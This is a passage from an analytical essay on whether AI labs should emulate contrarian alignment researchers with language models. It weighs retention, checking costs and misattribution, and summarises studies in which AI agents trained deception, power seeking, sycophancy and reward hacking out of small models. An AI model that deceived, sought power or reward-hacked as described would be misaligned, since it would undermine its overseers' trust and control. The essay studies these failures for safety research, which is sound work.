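The test is useful for discarding answers, but passing it doesn't show that an answer is what R would have said. A caricature passes easily, and so does an emulation that applies the researcher's old methods to a problem they don't suit, which was the most common failure human raters found in Gu and colleagues' study. A laboratory that asks a hundred questions will also find a few apparent differences by chance.

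### Correction by the researcher

If R is alive, the laboratory can ask her. Her answers also improve guesses about related questions she wasn't asked. Suppose her writings give evidence of her views on groups of agents, but with a noise variance three times V, the variance of her plausible deviations. The best guess then has a retention of w = V / (V + 3V) = 0.25. If she answers one closely related question, and her answer gives independent evidence with noise variance V, the combined noise variance is 0.75V and w rises to 0.57.

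She should give her own answer before reading the emulation's. A competent, plausible plan might otherwise pull her towards the consensus, and the laboratory would then record her agreement as proof that the emulation was accurate. Her reasons are also more useful than her number, because the model can reuse a premise such as "one agent could warn the others", while "10%" applies only to this budget.

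R's time is the main limit. If her emulation writes a thousand answers a week and she can check 20, she sees 2% of them. The swap test can help choose which ones. When her material made no difference to an answer and the decision matters, a few minutes with her may reveal a disagreement that the emulation lost completely. The laboratory should also send her some answers that passed, since any caricatures of her views would be among them.

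Even R may not have a considered view of a new problem when first asked about it. Her best work on single models might have taken her two years, including several months when she was wrong. A quick correction records her first reaction, which could be closer to the field's usual answer than the view she would reach after working on the problem.

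## Whether an idiosyncratic researcher is worth emulating

Correcting R's emulation takes time that she could spend on research, so a laboratory has to compare the emulation with its other options. It could have the same language model work as a generic AI researcher, tell that model to argue against the consensus, emulate someone more conventional, or pay R and give her AI tools.

Suppose a generic AI researcher gives the field's usual answer on how to check a large group of cooperating agents, and R's emulation keeps a quarter of her deviation from that answer. This is roughly the fraction the survey twins kept after correction for noise.

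| Who answers | Share of the budget for behavioural tests | Distance from the generic answer |
|---|---|---|
| A generic AI researcher | 80% | 0 points |
| The same model, told to argue against the consensus | Higher or lower, depending on which objection it picks | Unpredictable |
| A perfect emulation of R's conventional colleague | 75% | 5 points |
| An emulation of R with w = 0.25 | 62.5% | 17.5 points |
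| R, with AI tools | 10% | 70 points |

By the retention formula, R's emulation differs from the generic AI researcher by w × (her deviation) + error. A laboratory has no reason to expect the error to help, so any advantage has to come from the part of her deviation that the emulation retains.

A poor emulation of a contrarian can add more than an excellent emulation of a mainstream researcher, provided that it moves the answer in the right direction. R's colleague seems safer to emulate because reversion loses far less of him than of R, but even a perfect emulation of him moves the answer by only 5 points. An emulation of R moves it further than that once w is above about 0.07.

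Playing an expert might also improve a model's work, but that would not be a reason to emulate R, because a laboratory can tell its generic AI researcher that it is an expert too. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks and found that telling a model it was an expert in the subject usually helped or made no significant difference. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), however, reports that expert personas made models worse at multiple-choice questions in all four subject areas it covered. *Principled Personas* also found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, and only the emulation runs the risk of being given a name.

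### How good the generic AI researcher already is

Anthropic published some of the best evidence on this in August 2026, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

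Each score combined three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and measured how far a method had closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They reported that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

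For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

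Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people never saw their ideas tested and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people proposed about four ideas per failure. If all the ideas had been independent, equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would have been about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. Chen and colleagues add that stronger researchers, with more time and better incentives, might have done better.

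They also tested whether human guidance helped the agents. The 30 runs that began with a human idea reached similar scores to the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, some teams started with five different human ideas, one per agent. At first, their methods were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among nearly four families of technique, compared with about three for teams that shared one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs nearly every team used a single family.

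This is bad news for emulated contrarians as well as for human advisers. An emulation of R could start such a search with her unusual idea and still end up using everyone else's method, because methods are scored on how well they work on the benchmarks. However, the 28 researchers were not chosen for being contrarians. When language models rated novelty from 1 to 100, the human ideas for sycophancy scored 36 and those for power seeking scored 41, slightly below the agents' winning methods.

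The agents could also become more original without imitating anyone. In two further runs, a language model rejected any proposal it rated as not surprising enough, and the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking but less safe for sycophancy. A laboratory that only wants unusual methods for a measurable problem can therefore select for novelty directly, though some of the resulting methods may be less safe.

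### What a score leaves out

People already knew how to measure all these failures. Chen and colleagues showed how much this matters by having one team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse.

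Every safety score in the study came from observing how models behaved in tests, a kind of measurement R distrusts. An agent that adopted her objection would have gained nothing by it, even if she was right.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) retitled their revised paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, removing "reliably" and limiting the claim to well-characterised failures. They accept that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to judge.

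*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such research is different. People are bad at judging the answers to what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, as they are with Carlsmith's conceptual research. These tasks include deciding what a test result implies about a system's alignment, combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions, and judging whether a body of research is broad enough. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a mistaken safety assessment in alignment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

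The August study therefore provides little evidence about whether a generic AI researcher could replace R on these questions. It also gives no reason to think that an emulation of her could, since the emulation would run on the same kind of model and have just as much trouble telling whether its answer was right.

### Dissent on request

If a laboratory mainly wants opposition, it could tell the model to supply some. Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared them with people who sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and saw that two other people agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high award, either because they believed in it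 or because the experimenter had asked them to play that part. The experimenters wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both cases.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. The real dissenter worked better than all three, including one who was known to hold the view they argued. In an earlier study, devil's advocates had mostly led people to find more support for the view they already held.

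If the same words have more effect when listeners think someone believes them, R's name could make her emulation more useful than an anonymous devil's advocate. But the extra attention is deserved only if R would say what the emulation says. These experiments also involved people, and listeners may respond differently to a program they know has no stake in the matter.

Nemeth describes a substitute for a real dissenter. In Schlitz's interview with her, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing about why a decision they have just made is wrong. A language model could write that document in minutes, but Nemeth thinks the exercise works because the writers have to rethink their own decision, which they wouldn't do if they delegated the writing.

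Experiments with artificial opponents have had mixed results. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites a study in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with opposed personas debated before drafting a constitution, but the debate did not make the document more novel. One persona was visible in the debate but absent from the final text. Terwiesch and colleagues had an agent rewrite product ideas to make them bolder, and the ideas became much less varied.

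An instruction to disagree also doesn't specify how to disagree, whereas R's writings contain some information about which way she would go and why. To test whether the emulation uses this information, a laboratory can add a fourth condition to the swap test, in which the model receives instructions to oppose the field but no one's writings. If R's emulation gives the same answers as that model, the laboratory doesn't need to emulate R.

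### A living contrarian with AI tools

R's time is expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in language model fees. But R doesn't have to compete with the agents at what they do well. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

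R could use this arrangement to pursue a question that the field neglects. For example, she could prepare a set of small models, some of which behave well only when they recognise a test, and score methods on how accurately they identify those ones from the models' internals. If this took her 40 hours, her time would cost $6,000. Five generic agents could then spend 48 hours searching for methods, for another $960 plus the cost of processors. The agents would work on R's problem without having to think like her. Her emulation could try to design the benchmark instead, but that is the step where it might fall back on what the field usually measures.

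AI tools might also help contrarians be heard. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a randomised study of 22,467 peer reviews. Feedback from language models usually improved the reviews, and the reviewers updated 26.6% of them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) presents a system that takes junior members' private objections, rewords them and posts them in the group's discussion. In both cases, a living person supplies the judgement and can correct the model when it misses the point.

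### A decision rule

A rough rule brings these considerations together. Let s be the share of the portfolio gain that the emulation retains, where the portfolio gain is what a community gains by spreading its effort over competing approaches. Let q be the chance that the dissent is right, and V its value if it is right and people can use it. The emulation is then worth trying if:

**s × q × V > cost + expected harm**

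The share s differs from retention. In the extension of Kitcher's model where nine in ten dissenters revert, the community kept 23% of the gain if a few dissenters could make progress alone and 3% if their method needed a critical mass. The other numbers below are illustrative and assume a q of 0.02, a V of 1,000 and a cost of 2 for vetting the emulation's work.

| Situation | s | s × q × V | Cost + harm | Worth trying? |
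|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few dissenters can make progress alone | 0.23 | 4.6 | 2 | Yes |
| The method needs a critical mass | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2 | No |
| As in the first row, with an expected harm of 3 | 0.23 | 4.6 | 5 | No |
| As in the first row, but a generic AI researcher would supply 0.15 of the gain anyway | 0.08 | 1.6 | 2 | No |

The last row matters because the value of emulating R is only what it adds over the next best option. A model instructed to oppose behavioural testing might already provide much of what an emulation of R would.

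The rule is also very sensitive to q, which is unknown because nobody has a reliable count of failed dissenters. With no harm and V still at 1,000, the emulation breaks even if about 1 dissent in 115 is right when s = 0.23, or about 1 in 15 when s = 0.03.

On the same numbers, R's own work is worth 20 on average if she would deliver the whole gain. The emulation in the first row is worth 4.6 and costs 2, a net gain of 2.6, so paying R is better if she costs less than 17.4. A laboratory could also do both, but the emulation would then add only what R has no time to do.

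### The case for trying

The easiest argument for emulating R is the running cost. At the rates in Chen and colleagues' study, an hour of her time would cost as much as about 37 hours of an agent's. But someone has to check what the emulation produces, and an expert checker may cost as much per hour as R does. The swap test can reduce this cost by discarding some answers before anyone reads them.

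A laboratory can't hire a contrarian who has died, which removes one alternative to emulating them. But an emulation can misrepresent the researcher's views. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked both Dennett, who died in 2024, and an emulation of him whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs. The emulation answered that some existing robots already had them, while Dennett himself answered that smart machines don't have beliefs. Of 25 experts asked to pick out Dennett's answer, 11 chose the emulation's and only five chose his.

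Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025) that the emulation gave the view Dennett was famous for. Dennett had become more sceptical about AI late in life, but this scepticism made up a small part of the 15 books and 269 articles in the training data. An emulation can therefore revert to a person's own earlier opinions as well as to the field's. Giving recent writing more weight might help, although Schwitzgebel warns that relying too much on a small body of text can produce strange or unstable results. If the researcher is alive, someone can ask them which view is current.

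Contrarians have also written down many objections that other people forget to apply. An emulation could compare every new proposal with R's published criticisms, quote the relevant passage and explain why it might apply. A reader could then judge the objection without trusting that R would have made it. Gu and colleagues' instructions for profiling a researcher would support something like this, because they include a list of "taboos", meaning methods or assumptions that the person avoids or criticises. A generic AI researcher could search a list of objections without pretending to be R, and that may be the better way to do it, but the laboratory would still benefit from R's dissent.

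An emulation of R may be more useful as a critic than as an author. A critic can help by finding one flaw, whereas working out what R would do instead requires much more of her judgement. Generic AI systems are already good at criticism, however. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, where AI reviews scored above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, across 5,834 survey responses. The AI reviews' weaknesses included difficulty deciding which problems mattered most. R has strong opinions about which flaws are fatal, so an emulation that retained them could add something generic reviewers lack. No one seems to have tested whether an emulation would retain them.

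### The case against

The worst result for a laboratory might be to believe that it had consulted a sceptic when it hadn't. Suppose that R would reject half of all safety plans, and that her emulation, which has mostly reverted to the field's consensus, objects to 20% of the plans she would reject and 10% of those she would accept. If the emulation doesn't object to a plan, the chance that R would reject it falls only from 50% to 47%, whereas an objection raises it to 67%. Staff who read "R's emulation had no concerns" would probably feel much more reassured than a three-point drop justifies. These figures are invented, but they suggest that it would be sensible to investigate the emulation's objections and never count a lack of objections as approval.

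Emulations could also weaken the case for funding living dissenters. A funder might decide that R's papers and a language model subscription are enough. The funder would lose whatever the emulation fails to retain, along with everything R would have learned and written later. The best reply is that a cheap emulation could help R by showing more people what her approach has to offer, and its failures would show funders what they still need her for. There is little evidence on which effect would be larger. A laboratory could reduce the risk by paying researchers when it emulates them and setting aside time for them to correct the results.

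A third worry is that the emulation could produce many wrong objections. If R's emulation produced 1,000 objections and someone spent 15 minutes checking each, at $150 an hour the checking would cost $37,500. If 2% of the objections were right, finding each of those would cost $1,875. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the wrong ones to be hard to spot. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents that share weights and training data tend to make related mistakes.

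That similarity could reduce the work of checking, though. R's 1,000 objections might all depend on the same three premises. Researchers could group the objections by premise and test the premises first. This works less well for objections that depend on judgement or on details of a particular plan.

Misattribution has already caused trouble outside research laboratories. The writing-software company Grammarly offered an "expert review" tool that gave AI feedback in the names of well-known writers and academics, apparently without asking them. eWEEK's *Grammarly’s AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent* reports that they included at least one scholar who had recently died. Grammarly's parent company withdrew the tool in March 2026. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that the chief executive acknowledged experts'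 concerns that it "misrepresented their voices". The journalist Julia Angwin sued over the use of people's identities; the company says the lawsuit has no merit.

A contrarian has more to lose from this than most people, because an emulation that reverts to consensus could show R endorsing the tests she has spent years criticising. Consent, a clear label and direct quotation would help. The philosopher John Kaag spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for a chatbot that repeats his commentary word for word. This avoids inventing views for him, but the chatbot can't work out what he would think about a book he never discussed. For new problems, the laboratory could leave R's name off the answer and cite only the premises taken from her work.

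### Where to try it first

The most promising candidates are contrarians who have written a great deal, argue from explicit premises and have not recently changed their minds. Emulation is also more useful when the researcher has died or has too little time to review every proposal. Some of MIRI's researchers fit this description. A good first task for the emulation would be to look for ways a proposed safety measure could fail, since one correct objection would be useful and engineers could often test it soon. If the emulation finds nothing, the laboratory has lost little, as long as nobody treats the result as an endorsement of the measure.

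Emulation looks much less promising for researchers like Robin Warren, whose work starts from observation more than from explicit argument. Laboratories also have little reason to emulate anyone to raise a score on an established benchmark, because generic agents already do this well. A research programme that needs a critical mass of dissenters is a poor choice too. The least suitable task is deciding whether to release a powerful system. The laboratory might be unable to check the answer before acting on it, and an emulation that had lost R's objections could help justify a decision she would have opposed.
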